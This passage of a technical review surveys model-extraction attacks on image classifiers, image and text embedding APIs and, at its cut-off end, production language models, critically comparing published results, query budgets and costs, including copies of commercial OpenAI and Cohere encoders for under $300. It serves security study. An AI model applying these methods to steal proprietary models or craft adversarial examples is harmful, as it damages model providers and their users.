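Jiang and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the votes of many separately trained networks are well calibrated, so that a class with 70% of the votes is right 70% of the time, then the expected disagreement between two networks equals their expected error. Deep networks trained on ordinary pictures come close to meeting this condition, but they do so less reliably when the test images are of a different kind from the training images. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues found that the equality held approximately for most pairs of image styles, but failed when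 networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. An attacker's students train on images with no recognizable content and then have to work on photographs, so the equality may not hold for them.

The guarantees don't strictly carry over to dual students. Seung and colleagues assume that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the target perfectly, whereas Beetham and colleagues copy a ResNet-34 with smaller ResNet-18s. Gradient descent from two random starts also doesn't sample evenly from all the students that fit the answers, and the students may at times not fit all the earlier answers. The theory makes it plausible that disagreement is a good guide to error, but the exponential rate applies to much simpler models.

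The generator removes one weakness of the original method. Seung and colleagues drew random inputs until one split the committee, and they note that this takes longer and longer as the students improve. They suggest that methods that construct queries directly may be better. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, compare model stealing to query synthesis, a kind of active learning in which the learner may invent any input. People can struggle to label invented images, which may not look like anything, but a prediction API will label any input in the right format. Jindal (2024), in *Army of Thieves*, also uses disagreement in model stealing, but to select samples rather than generate them.

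### Comparing the gradients

Beetham and colleagues also tested their substitution directly. With full access to a target of their own, they computed the gradient that the generator would ideally use: the true slope, at each pixel, of the distance between a student and the target. They then compared it with the two substitutes available to an attacker, the gradient of the distance between two students and DFME's estimate by forward differences. The measure they describe is the distance between normalized gradients:

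f(x) = ‖ g/‖g‖ − ĝ/‖ĝ‖ ‖₂

where g is the true gradient and ĝ the substitute. Dividing each by its length leaves only its direction. The result is 0 if the two point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. (The printed formula divides the loss by its own size before taking the gradient. Taken literally, that gives the slope of the number 1, which is always zero, so the formula presumably contains a slip.)

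The dual student gradient was closer to the true gradient than DFME's estimate was, on both generated images and real CIFAR-10 test images, and with both soft and hard labels. But DFME is a weak baseline for this comparison, because the one-direction estimates that Truong and colleagues use typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true gradient. This makes the distance above 1.40, almost the same as for two unrelated directions.

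The two substitutes also have different kinds of error. The errors of forward differences are mostly random, so they tend to cancel out over the many images and steps that train a generator. The dual student gradient is the exact gradient of a different quantity, and its errors can repeat. Take the image for which the students give cat probabilities of 10% and 30% and the target gives 70%. To increase the second student's error, the generator should produce images that lower that student's 30%, moving it away from the target, but to increase the disagreement between the students, it should produce images that raise the 30%. The substitute therefore has the wrong sign for the second student, and averaging over more images of this kind wouldn't correct it. Comparing the substitutes one image at a time counts random and repeated errors alike, so it probably makes the dual student method look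 somewhat better than it is.

It is also unclear how much a better gradient helps. With a large query budget, even the target's true gradient barely improved MAZE. This suggests that some of the dual student method's advantage over DFME may come from using every query to train the students. Having two students to average may also help a little. Beetham and colleagues don't separate these effects.

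### Why hard labels are enough

Forward differences don't work when the target returns only hard labels. The dual student generator's loss stays the same in that case, because it is the ℓ1 distance between the two students' probabilities, which the attacker can always read in full, and doesn't use the target's output. Only the students' loss changes, from the ℓ1 distance to the cross-entropy with the target's label.

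The argument also applies to labels. If one student labels an image "cat" and the other labels it "fox", at least one of them differs from the target. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that if the target labels it "dog", both students differ from the target and can learn from its answer. Beetham and colleagues expect such images to matter most in the hard-label setting, where much of the students' correction comes from difficult examples.

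But the generator maximizes the difference between the students' probabilities, which can differ even when their labels match. In the first example above, the students gave cat 50% and 80%. Their disagreement was 0.6, yet both would predict "cat", as would the target. The attacker can't tell from a hard label which student is closer to the target's 70%. Training on that label pushes both towards 100%, so the first student initially moves closer to the target while the second moves further away. A hard-label attack therefore uses some queries on differences in confidence that the labels can't resolve.

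Hard labels make it possible to attack a classifier without knowing its list of classes. Beetham and colleagues start the students with no classes and add an output to each student whenever the target returns a new label. The method then depends on the generator reaching every class by itself, since the attacker can't tell if one is missing.

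## What dual students achieved and what has followed

Beetham and colleagues tested the dual student method on six image classifiers. They used a ResNet-34 for every target, a ResNet-18 for every student, and the same generator design as DFME. They allowed 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2 million for the four easier tasks, which include GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table compares accuracy on real test images.

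| Task | Target | DFME, soft labels | Dual students, soft labels | DFME, hard labels | Dual students, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 99.15% | 99.36% | 97.85% | 99.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.84% | 85.17% | 91.17% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
| GTSRB | 97.21% | 96.35% | 96.40% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
| SVHN | 96.20% | 95.33% | 95.72% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 91.34% | 68.40% | 78.72% |
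| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 45.32% | 6.91% | 9.77% |

Dual students do best in every comparison, though on three of the tasks DFME was already within about a point of the target with soft labels. If anything, the hard-label comparison favours DFME. Its forward differences need probabilities, which hard labels don't provide, so Beetham and colleagues looked for a training loss that would suit it better. The one they chose raised DFME's CIFAR-10 score from 56.35% to 68.40% but made dual students worse. The table has no error bars, so the smallest differences may be chance.

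In the harder version of the attack, where the students start without knowing how many classes there are, they reached 74.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hard labels. Not knowing the number of classes lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, at least on this ten-class dataset.

### Where the saved queries come from

Dual students reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 6.43 million queries, compared with 11.56 million for DFME. Part of that saving comes from not estimating gradients, which takes two of every seven DFME queries. The third column below excludes those queries by multiplying DFME's total by 5/7.

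| Accuracy reached | DFME, all queries | DFME, only those that trained the student | Dual students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.49 million | 3.57 million |
| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.01 million | 5.54 million |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 8.26 million | 6.43 million |

Up to 80% accuracy, dual students needed slightly more training answers than DFME, so their whole advantage came from not using queries to estimate gradients. The students seem to have learned more from each training answer only at 85%. Even that is uncertain, because Beetham and colleagues read these numbers off a graph, and Truong and colleagues had reported that DFME needed 10.0 million queries to reach 85%, of which about 7.1 million trained the student. By that count, the generator's better gradient saves about a tenth of the training answers.

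Averaging the two students' outputs adds little. Rosenthal and colleagues scored the pair and the individual students separately in DisGUIDE, a similar two-student attack from the same year. The pair scored 0.07 points higher on CIFAR-10 with soft labels and 1.5 points higher on CIFAR-100 with hard labels.

### Against DFMS, and on top of it

DFMS-HL, which trains its generator on drawn shapes, was a stronger rival than DFME. With hard labels, it beat dual students in Beetham and colleagues' own tests, scoring 79.61% against 78.72% on CIFAR-10 and 35.78% against 9.77% on CIFAR-100.

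They then combined the two methods by pairing a finished DFMS-HL student with an untrained second student and a new generator, and running the dual student attack for another million queries. The CIFAR-10 score rose from 79.61% to 85.06%. Most of that gain may only make up for a weak re-run of DFMS-HL, since Sanyal and colleagues had originally reported 84.5% against a target of nearly the same accuracy. In a more convincing second test, fine-tuning reached 88.46%, starting from a setting in which Sanyal and colleagues had reported 85.92%. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, fine-tuning added only 0.6 points.

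The soft-label comparison is unclear because the paper and its supplement report different results. The paper reports 88.51% for DFMS-SL, the soft-label version of DFMS, while the supplement reports 83.02% for what appears to be the same experiment. Both report 89.38% after fine-tuning, so the gain is either 0.9 or 6.4 points. The supplement also cites the 91.24% that Sanyal and colleagues had published for DFMS-SL. Dual students score a tenth of a point higher than that, while the fine-tuned copy scores lower.

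### Fooling the target

A copy can be more useful for attacking the target than for replacing it. Beetham and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 students to make adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes a picture in several small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. They limited the change in each colour value to 3/255 of its range, because larger changes fooled the target almost every time, whichever copy they used.

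Adversarial examples made on a soft-label dual student fooled the target 91.04% of the time, compared with 83.59% for those made on DFME's student and 96.78% for those made with the target's own gradients, which an outsider can't see. Surprisingly, examples made on a network trained on the target's real training pictures, which the attacker lacks, worked only 55.01% of the time. When the aim was to make the target choose one particular wrong class, examples made on the dual student worked 61.96% of the time, and those made on the network trained on real data worked 28.33% of the time.

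Beetham and colleagues explain that millions of queries have made the students' gradients similar to the target's. A student learns the target's mistakes as well as its task, whereas a separately trained network makes its own mistakes. The hard-label results fit this explanation, since labels contain less information about the target's gradients, and the attack's success rate dropped to 62.21%. But a copy's accuracy doesn't show how similar it is to the target. The DFMS-HL student was less than a percentage point more accurate than the hard-label dual student, but its adversarial examples fooled the target 72.40% of the time.

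Oddly, with a cruder, single-step attack, examples made on the dual student did better than examples made with the target's own gradients (62.35% against 45.00%). Beetham and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the target's gradients are noisier and that noise disrupts a single-step attack more than a multi-step one.

### A hundred classes

The method clearly failed on CIFAR-100. The students reached 45.32% accuracy with soft labels and 9.77% with hard labels, while the target reached 77.99%. A shortage of queries is an unlikely cause, because 20 million queries spread evenly would be 200,000 per class, and the real training set has 500 pictures per class. The queries weren't spread evenly, though. The generator covered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 better than DFME's did, but not the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, and Beetham and colleagues suggested adding a term to balance the classes.

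In an ethics statement, Beetham and colleagues judged that data-free stealing was "not an immediate concern" because existing methods scaled poorly to useful or valuable problems. That was a fair reading of their own results, but DisGUIDE did far better on CIFAR-100 the same year. With 10 million queries, half as many as Beetham and colleagues used, Rosenthal and colleagues reached 69.47% accuracy with soft labels and 58.72% with hard labels, again copying a ResNet-34 into ResNet-18s. DisGUIDE also searches for disagreement, so that approach was not the cause of the earlier poor results. It adds a class-diversity term, retrains on saved answers and turns one generated image in eight grey. The diversity term probably explains most of the improvement, given what Beetham and colleagues had seen, but no experiment removes it alone.

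*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) took this approach further. It uses eight generators, so that if one produces too few images of a class, another can make up for it. The attack produces 1,000 candidate images at a time and sends the target only 250, choosing equal numbers from each class the two students predict and favouring the images on which they disagree most. The 750 discarded images use no queries. With soft labels and 10 million queries, the copy scored 75.96% on CIFAR-100 against the target's 77.52%, and it agreed with the target on 89.56% of test images. It matched DisGUIDE's final score after 2.43 million queries.

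Hard labels remained more difficult. The CaBaGE copy got 64.45%, although in that test the attacker also had to discover the classes. (The paper presents this as the first attack of its kind, but Beetham and colleagues had done it on CIFAR-10 a year earlier.)

By 2024, an attacker who could see a classifier's probabilities could copy it even if it sorted small images into a hundred classes, but the queries were still expensive. Rosenthal and colleagues estimated that 20 million queries would cost up to $100,000, or half a cent each. At that rate, the 10 million queries behind CaBaGE's best copy would cost $50,000, though anyone can train such a classifier from public data. An attack at that price would make sense only against a much more valuable model.

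### When to stop

An attacker without real pictures can't measure how good the copy is, and the copy's accuracy may swing widely during training. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* documents these swings for DisGUIDE with hard labels on CIFAR-10. An attacker who stopped after 7.4 million queries would have had a student with 51.43% accuracy, compared with 74.10% after 8.8 million. The paper attributes the swings to the generator, which changes every round and so changes the kind of image the students learn from.

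Its remedy, MetaDFME, keeps a slow-moving generator in the background. Each round, the attacker copies this generator, trains the copy for two steps to increase the students' disagreement, and uses the copy to make the queries. The original then moves only part of the way towards the copy:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ)

where θ stands for the original's parameters, θ̂ for the copy's, and ε for a number that sets how far to move. Because every round starts from a generator that has changed less, the images should change less too. After 10 million hard-label queries MetaDFME reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.82% and 50.21% for DisGUIDE.

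Those DisGUIDE scores are well below the ones Rosenthal and colleagues reported, which were 87.93% on CIFAR-10 with 8 million queries and 62.04% on CIFAR-100 in a comparable set-up. According to *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, the original experiments scaled the target's data to the same range as the generator's output, which an attacker would rarely know how to do, and the new ones did not. That could well explain the gap. However, Rosenthal and colleagues ran a related test of whether it helps to know how the target preprocesses its inputs, and found almost no difference with soft labels (93.45% against 93.36%). MetaDFME's score on CIFAR-10 is also lower than DisGUIDE's original one, so its lead holds only under the stricter conditions.

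The swings matter most to an attacker who has to stop early. In the re-run, DisGUIDE's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.20% in the second quarter of the budget, 73.40% in the third and 80.94% in the last, which was close to its final accuracy. In the original experiments, each run's best score was on average only a point above its final score, so an attacker who can use the whole planned budget loses little by being unable to test the copy along the way.

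Choosing the settings is a harder problem to solve. For example, the accuracy of dual students depends heavily on the number of student steps per generator step, and an attacker with no test pictures cannot find the right number. For this reason, *CaBaGE* uses nearly the same settings for every target, and it lists the lack of any way to check them as an unsolved problem for real-world attacks.

### Larger pictures

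Results are much weaker beyond the CIFAR datasets. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and its images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR's. With 2 million hard-label queries, CaBaGE's copy of a Tiny ImageNet classifier reached 15.36% accuracy, against the target's 59.28%, and DisGUIDE's copy reached 11.87%. With the same budget, CaBaGE reached 43.75% on CIFAR-100. Rosenthal and colleagues did not try a larger budget on Tiny ImageNet, so it isn't clear whether more queries would raise the accuracy.

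The number of classes seems to matter more than the kind of picture. On a 12-class selection from ImageNet, 250,000 queries produced a copy with 46.83% accuracy, compared with the target's 72.96%. On CIFAR-10, the same budget and type of network gave 33.35%. This compares only one target from each dataset, so it is suggestive at best.

The CaBaGE paper also shows that published query counts can be too low. The paper on IDEAL, an earlier attack, had claimed good results from very few queries. When Rosenthal and colleagues read the code, they found that IDEAL also sent flipped and shifted versions of each generated image to the target but counted them all as one query. For the CIFAR sets, each image had up to 162 possible versions. Without the extra versions, IDEAL's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 20.40%. Wang and Luan (2026) still describe IDEAL as needing one query per image.

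### Borrowing a trained image generator

All of these attacks start with a generator that produces noise, and they use many queries before it produces anything better. A newer group of attacks starts with a diffusion model, a generator already trained on a huge collection of real pictures to produce realistic ones. Stable Diffusion is a well-known example that anyone can download.

The simplest version needs no search. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, trained a student on the resulting pictures, and then sent some of the pictures to the target for hard labels. With 5,000 queries, the student scored 81.51% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.92% for the target. DisGUIDE, which needs millions of queries, scored 12.57% with the same number.

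However, the student had already reached 80.6% accuracy before the first query, using Stable Diffusion and the class names. Training on 5,000 answers from the target added about a point, and 200,000 answers brought it only to 87.86%. This is much less impressive as theft than the headline suggests, though the target's owner may not care how a competitor's model reached 80%.

The approach scales better. On Tiny ImageNet, Shi and colleagues reached 45.97% accuracy with 200,000 queries, compared with the target model's 64.55%. CaBaGE reached 15.36% with ten times as many queries, against a slightly weaker target. On ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, 1,000 queries gave 69.97%, compared with the target's 92.26%. However, the attacker has to know the class names, and the generator has to be able to draw them. Names like "church" and "parachute" are easy, but an internal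 code for a type of weld defect would probably not work. Nobody has tested that here.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches the compact blocks of numbers that Stable Diffusion turns into pictures, instead of prompting the model with class names. It looks for blocks whose pictures leave the target uncertain. It keeps a running statistical estimate of that uncertainty for blocks it hasn't tried, picks a promising one, and queries the target with a cluster of pictures generated around it. The student then trains on the target's outputs.

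After 2,000 hard-label queries, the DiMEx student agreed with the target on 52.1% of SVHN pictures, compared with 35.6% for DFME and 45.2% for an attack that uses real photographs. A copy that disagrees with the target on almost half the pictures is of little use, and Truong and colleagues had copied the SVHN classifier to 84.1% with pure noise. By 100,000 queries, at least one older method had overtaken DiMEx on four of the five datasets. DiMEx still led on CIFAR-100, where it reached 59.4%.

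There are reasons to treat even these numbers with caution. DiMEx scores each picture by the entropy of the target's answer, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. With hard labels, one class gets probability 1, so every picture scores zero and the score can't guide the algorithm as printed. The baselines are also hard to believe. Thesia and Suthar report that DFME reached 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 hard-label queries, while Beetham and colleagues got 68.40% accuracy from it with 20 million. Agreement and accuracy can't differ by more than the target's error rate, so the difference in measures doesn't explain the gap. The targets in DiMEx started from networks trained on ImageNet, though, which may have made them easier to copy.

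The paper also describes other people's work carelessly. It invents expansions for the names of two methods, BESA and PRADA, that contradict the titles in its own reference list, and it credits DisGUIDE to the wrong people. None of this shows that the 52.1% is wrong, but the result needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

### Is a pretrained generator data-free?

An attack that uses a diffusion model is data-free in the literal sense that the attacker has neither the target's training data nor a collected set of substitutes. Thesia and Suthar call DiMEx data-free, and Wang and Luan use the same label for another attack based on Stable Diffusion. But Beetham and colleagues thought that even using computer-drawn triangles broke the data-free rule, and a diffusion model contains far more information about real photographs than triangles do. A generator that can teach a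 student to classify CIFAR-10 at 80.6% without any queries to the target is in effect a surrogate dataset that somebody else has collected.

The distinction matters most for models trained on rare data, because a pretrained generator helps only to the extent that its training data included similar images. Thesia and Suthar mention medical and industrial images as cases where public substitutes run out, but they test on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. Providers should assume that attackers have good images of common subjects, whether or not an attack is called data-free. For rare subjects, the evidence still comes from generators trained from scratch, and the 2023 judgement of Beetham and colleagues has held up better. None of the attacks above has been shown to work on the full thousand classes of ImageNet or on a specialised commercial model.

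### Foundation models and text

The newest work on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, relies even more on borrowed knowledge. Wang and Luan describe E³, which uses language to choose its samples and achieves results similar to those of earlier generator-based attacks with about 0.5% of the queries. They also describe Lion, which copied abilities of ChatGPT with 70,000 queries. In a loop that resembles the disagreement game, a language model writes new instructions of the kind that Lion's student still handles badly. Other researchers found that random or unrelated text can be enough to copy classifiers built on BERT, an early language model.

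In the Lion and BERT attacks, the student was itself a pretrained language model, so the queries only had to transfer a particular skill. The student in the image experiments was a ResNet-18 with random starting weights, which had to learn everything from the target's answers. Because good pretrained text models are free to download, the image experiments probably overstate how many queries it would take to copy a text model. They also don't show whether a generator is worth training when ordinary text is so easy to find. *CaBaGE* notes that this whole family of attacks is untested on data other than images and on targets whose training classes are very unequal in size.

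## How embedding models are stolen

Most published attacks on embedding models don't use a generator. The attacker sends ordinary pictures or texts to the API, stores the vectors it returns, and trains a student to produce the same vectors for the same inputs. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) calls this direct extraction. It needs a surrogate dataset, so it isn't data-free, but unlabelled pictures and text are easy to find for most subjects.

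Most of the targets in this research are image encoders trained by contrastive learning. The training program makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it. It then adjusts the encoder so that the two versions get similar vectors and different pictures get dissimilar ones. This requires no labels, but it does require a great deal of data and computing, which the thief hopes to avoid paying for.

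### What each loss teaches the student

Write t for the target's vector and s for the student's, each with d numbers. The simplest loss is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/d) Σₖ (tₖ − sₖ)²

It is zero only when every number matches, so the student has to learn both the direction and the length of the target's vector. The cosine loss depends on direction alone:

cosine loss = 1 − (t·s) / (‖t‖ ‖s‖)

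If t is (0.6, 0.8) and s is (1.2, 1.6), the MSE is 0.5 but the cosine loss is 0, because the vectors point the same way. A search engine that uses cosine similarity would rank documents the same way with either vector. When both models return vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the vectors is twice the cosine loss, so the two losses differ only by a constant factor.

InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, compares the student's vector for input i with the target's vectors for every input j in the batch:

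InfoNCE = −log [ exp(cos(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(sᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity and τ is a temperature. The fraction is a softmax over the batch, so the loss trains the student to identify which target vector in the batch belongs to each input. The student learns to tell inputs apart as well as to match the right vector.

A perfect copy of the target doesn't have the lowest InfoNCE loss, because the loss also falls when the student separates similar inputs more than the target does. Suppose a batch contains a fox, a cat and a truck, and the target's fox vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its cat vector and 0.1 with its truck vector. At a temperature of 0.1, a student that returns exactly the target's fox vector has a loss of about 0.13. If the student's vector is instead 8 degrees off, on the side away from the cat, the loss drops to about 0.06. This extra separation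 may help a thief who wants to build classifiers. It should be a drawback for one who needs vectors interchangeable with the target's, although no experiment here isolates that effect.

### Vectors against labels

Dziedzic and colleagues tested whether vectors give away more than labels. Their target was an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, which returns 512 numbers per picture. To score an encoder, they froze it, trained a single linear layer on its vectors to do a labelled task, and measured accuracy on test pictures. The target scored 79.0% on CIFAR-10, and a copy made from its vectors scored 75.5%. When they added a classification layer to the same target and copied it from its labels, the copy scored 66.9%.

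The gap was wider on house numbers (SVHN), a task the labels don't cover, where the copy made from vectors scored 69.6% and the copy made from labels scored 38.1%. A student trained on the labels learns to sort images into ten classes of animals and vehicles, whereas the vectors also describe edges, shapes and colours that help with digits. The SVHN result is also more reliable, because the queries for the vector copy were 9,000 pictures from CIFAR-10's test set, which may have inflated its CIFAR-10 score.

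Even a classifier's full probabilities are less useful to an attacker than an encoder's vectors. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) attacked a similar CIFAR-10 encoder using photographs from another dataset, STL10. Copying the vectors gave 50.0% accuracy, while copying the probabilities of a classifier built on the same encoder gave 35.9%.

Dziedzic and colleagues also used a harder target, a public encoder that was trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures and returns 2,048 numbers for each input. The table gives the accuracy of copies trained with InfoNCE on ImageNet pictures.

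| Downstream task | Target | 50,000 queries | 200,000 queries | 250,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.33% | 65.2% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.45% | 35.1% | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| SVHN | 79.39% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |

The student scored 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST, close to the target's 91.9%, but it had already reached 88.5% after 50,000 queries. CIFAR-100 is a better test of what the student failed to learn, and there it was still 18 points behind the target after 200,000 queries. The SVHN score falls and then jumps by 23 points, so single figures in this table are not very reliable.

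These queries were the target's own training pictures, which most attackers wouldn't have, but that seems to matter little. With 50,000 ImageNet pictures the target had never seen, the copy scored 35.3% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the 35.1% above.

The choice of loss mattered much more. With 200,000 queries, MSE gave 22.6% on CIFAR-100 and InfoNCE gave 53.4%. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that MSE tends to be better with few queries and InfoNCE with many. Their ImageNet results support only the claim about many queries, since InfoNCE was already ahead on every task at 50,000 queries when the queries were ImageNet pictures.

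Dziedzic and colleagues tried a more elaborate attack, but it did worse than direct extraction. Contrastive training usually passes the vectors through a small extra network, the projection head, which the developers discard afterwards. The attack tried to rebuild this head before copying the encoder. On the CIFAR-10 target, the resulting copy scored 59.9%, while direct extraction with the best-performing contrastive loss scored 76.9%.

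### Getting more out of each query

An attacker with few pictures can create more training examples by altering them, as the encoder's developers did, but querying the target for every altered version quickly becomes expensive. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids this expense by exploiting the target's contrastive training, which makes it give a picture and its altered versions nearly the same vector. The attacker queries each original picture once, stores the vector, and trains the student to return it for the original and every altered version.

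Liu and colleagues tested this on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,500 ImageNet pictures as queries and traffic-sign recognition (GTSRB) as the downstream task. The target encoder scored 80.67% on this task.

| How the attacker got the encoder | Queries | Accuracy on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training on the 2,500 pictures, without the target | 0 | 71.40% |
| Copying the vectors, no altered versions | 2,500 | 51.50% |
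| Altered versions, with a new query for each | 252,500 | 79.11% |
| Altered versions, reusing the stored vector (StolenEncoder) | 2,500 | 79.17% |

Reusing the stored vector saved 99% of the queries and did not lower accuracy. When no altered versions were used, stealing gave worse results than training an encoder on the same pictures without the target. That encoder reached 71.40%, so stealing with altered versions added only about 8 points.

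Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's paid image encoder with 5,000 queries, which cost $16, and told the company about the weakness. On four tasks, classifiers built on the copy reached between 95% and 102% of the accuracy of classifiers built on the original, which had cost $931.60 to train and test through the paid API. They also copied OpenAI's public CLIP image encoder, using 113,000 pictures, less than 0.03% of the number it was trained on. Classifiers built on that copy reached at least 93% of the original accuracy. But the four tasks were recognizing digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, which are fairly easy, and an attacker could probably have reached some of that accuracy without access to the target.

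Sha and colleagues' attack, Cont-Steal, uses more queries. In every pass through the pictures, it sends one altered version of each picture to the target and another to the student. A contrastive loss then pulls together the two vectors that come from the same picture and pushes apart those from different pictures. Unlike plain InfoNCE, it also pushes the student's vectors for different pictures away from each other. Sha and colleagues argue that the other pictures' vectors serve as anchors that help to fix each vector's position. On a CIFAR-10 encoder with STL10 photographs as queries, Cont-Steal's copy scored 71.4%, compared with 45.7% for a conventional MSE copy.

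The comparison doesn't show that the contrastive loss caused the improvement, because the conventional attack used no altered versions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, altered versions alone raised accuracy from 51.50% to 79.17%.

In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) object to StolenEncoder's shortcut. They found that when the attacker's pictures differ from the target's training data, the vectors of some altered versions are mixed in with the vectors of other pictures, so training the student to match one stored vector can be misleading. Their method, RDA, queries the target with several altered versions of each picture, usually ten, and averages the resulting vectors into one, called a prototype. The student then trains on the prototypes without further queries, using a loss that combines a contrastive term with terms for direction and length.

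Wu and colleagues ran all four attacks on the same CIFAR-10 encoder with the same 2,500 images. The scores below are percentages of the target's accuracy, and the last column is the average over seven tasks.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (MSE) | 2,500 | 45.4% | 20.3% | 64.0% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 68.8% | 63.7% | 82.1% |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 73.9% | 95.6% | 88.5% |
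| RDA, one query per picture | 2,500 | 77.5% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| RDA, ten queries per picture | 25,000 | 83.1% | 101.6% | 93.7% |

With one query per picture, RDA has nothing to average, so its lead of almost 8 points over StolenEncoder must come from its loss and training method. Averaging ten vectors per picture adds another 4 points but takes ten times as many queries. An attacker who has more pictures gets better results by querying new ones than by repeating old ones. With 2,500 queries in total, RDA scored 76.36% on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 different pictures and 65.38% with 500 pictures queried five times each.

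The query counts also affect whether Cont-Steal saves money. Sha and colleagues estimated that an attack costs about $12, including $10 for queries at $1 per thousand, compared with $59 for training the same encoder from scratch. That $10 seems to count each picture only once. At the 250,000 queries in Wu and colleagues' comparison, the fees would be $250, and training the encoder from scratch would be cheaper.

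Researchers disagree on the best loss. On traffic signs, Liu and colleagues got 79.43% with Euclidean distance and 61.07% with cosine loss. Wu and colleagues got the opposite result on the same task, with 32.79% for MSE and 55.53% for cosine. Both groups attacked encoders trained contrastively on CIFAR-10, but they used different student networks and trained the downstream classifier differently, and neither group isolated the cause. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the full RDA loss averaged 73.3% over seven tasks and the cosine loss 72.5%, so RDA's extra components added little to the average.

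### Copying commercial text encoders

Most embedding APIs sell access to text encoders. Dziedzic and others published an attack in 2023 that copied sentence encoders, but they assumed that the attacker knew the target's design and training data. Tamber and colleagues assumed neither when they attacked OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* and Cohere's *embed-english-v3.0* in 2024. They sent 8.7 million web passages and search queries to each API and trained students with the cosine loss. The students started from BERT, which had already been trained on English text. A final linear layer gave their vectors the same number of dimensions as the target's.

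Stealing each model cost under $300. API fees were about $68 for Cohere and $88 for OpenAI, and renting a graphics processor to train the larger student cost about $198.

Tamber and colleagues tested the copies on BEIR, a collection of search tests on subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rates the first ten results of each search, giving more weight to those near the top. The student can embed the queries, the documents or both in place of the target.

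| Which model encodes what | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target encodes everything | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Large student encodes only the queries | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| Large student encodes only the documents | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Large student encodes everything | 47.1 | 46.7 |

A student that encodes both queries and documents is a stand-alone replacement for the target, and it loses between 5 and 6 points. A student that encodes only the queries suits an existing customer, whose query vectors must match the vectors that the target has already put in the database. With the student copied from Cohere's model, the customer could keep that database, stop paying for searches and lose less than a point. Anyone who obtained a copy of the database could search it the same way.

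The ability to search a database that the victim's model has filled is probably the most valuable thing a stolen text encoder offers. For ordinary search, other models work about as well. Tamber and colleagues cite one that other researchers trained without stealing anything. It is the size of the smaller BERT model and scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. A thief who only wants good search results could use a model like that, but it can't search a database that OpenAI's or Cohere's model has filled.

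The OpenAI copy was less useful for this purpose, since using it to encode only the queries lowered the score by 5 points. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was easier to copy because it also descends from BERT, which they infer from its public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They advise providers to start from a model that outsiders can't guess. The BERT explanation is plausible but untested. They copied only two models, and OpenAI's vectors are also three times as long as Cohere's, which could explain the difference.

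Both copies did best on text similar to their training data. On two test sets drawn from the same web passages, the large Cohere student averaged 71.8, slightly above the target's 71.1. On a fact-checking test, it scored 70.7 against the target's 89.0. A smaller student of the Cohere model still averaged 67.5 on the web passages with only 100,000 texts, which cost less than a dollar in API fees. The equivalent OpenAI student reached 59.4, against its target's 71.7.

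The contrastive loss that Sha and colleagues proposed for images did badly here. On six test sets, students trained on 100,000 texts averaged 52.1 with the cosine loss, but 47.1 or 21.2 with the contrastive loss, depending on the temperature. Tamber and colleagues suggest that pushing apart similar texts, as in the example of the fox and the cat, may harm the student. They didn't tune the temperature carefully, so a better setting might narrow the gap.

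One student can also learn from two targets. Tamber and colleagues joined each text's OpenAI and Cohere vectors end to end and trained a student to return the combined vector. It averaged 57.7 on the same six test sets, compared with 56.7 for a student trained only on Cohere's vectors and 55.0 for one trained only on OpenAI's.

### Recovering the parameters themselves

All of these students imitate the target's behaviour with their own parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted some of a target's actual parameters. They attacked text-generating language models, not embedding models, and recovered only the last layer.

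In such a model, the earlier layers turn the text so far into a hidden vector g of h numbers. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W·g

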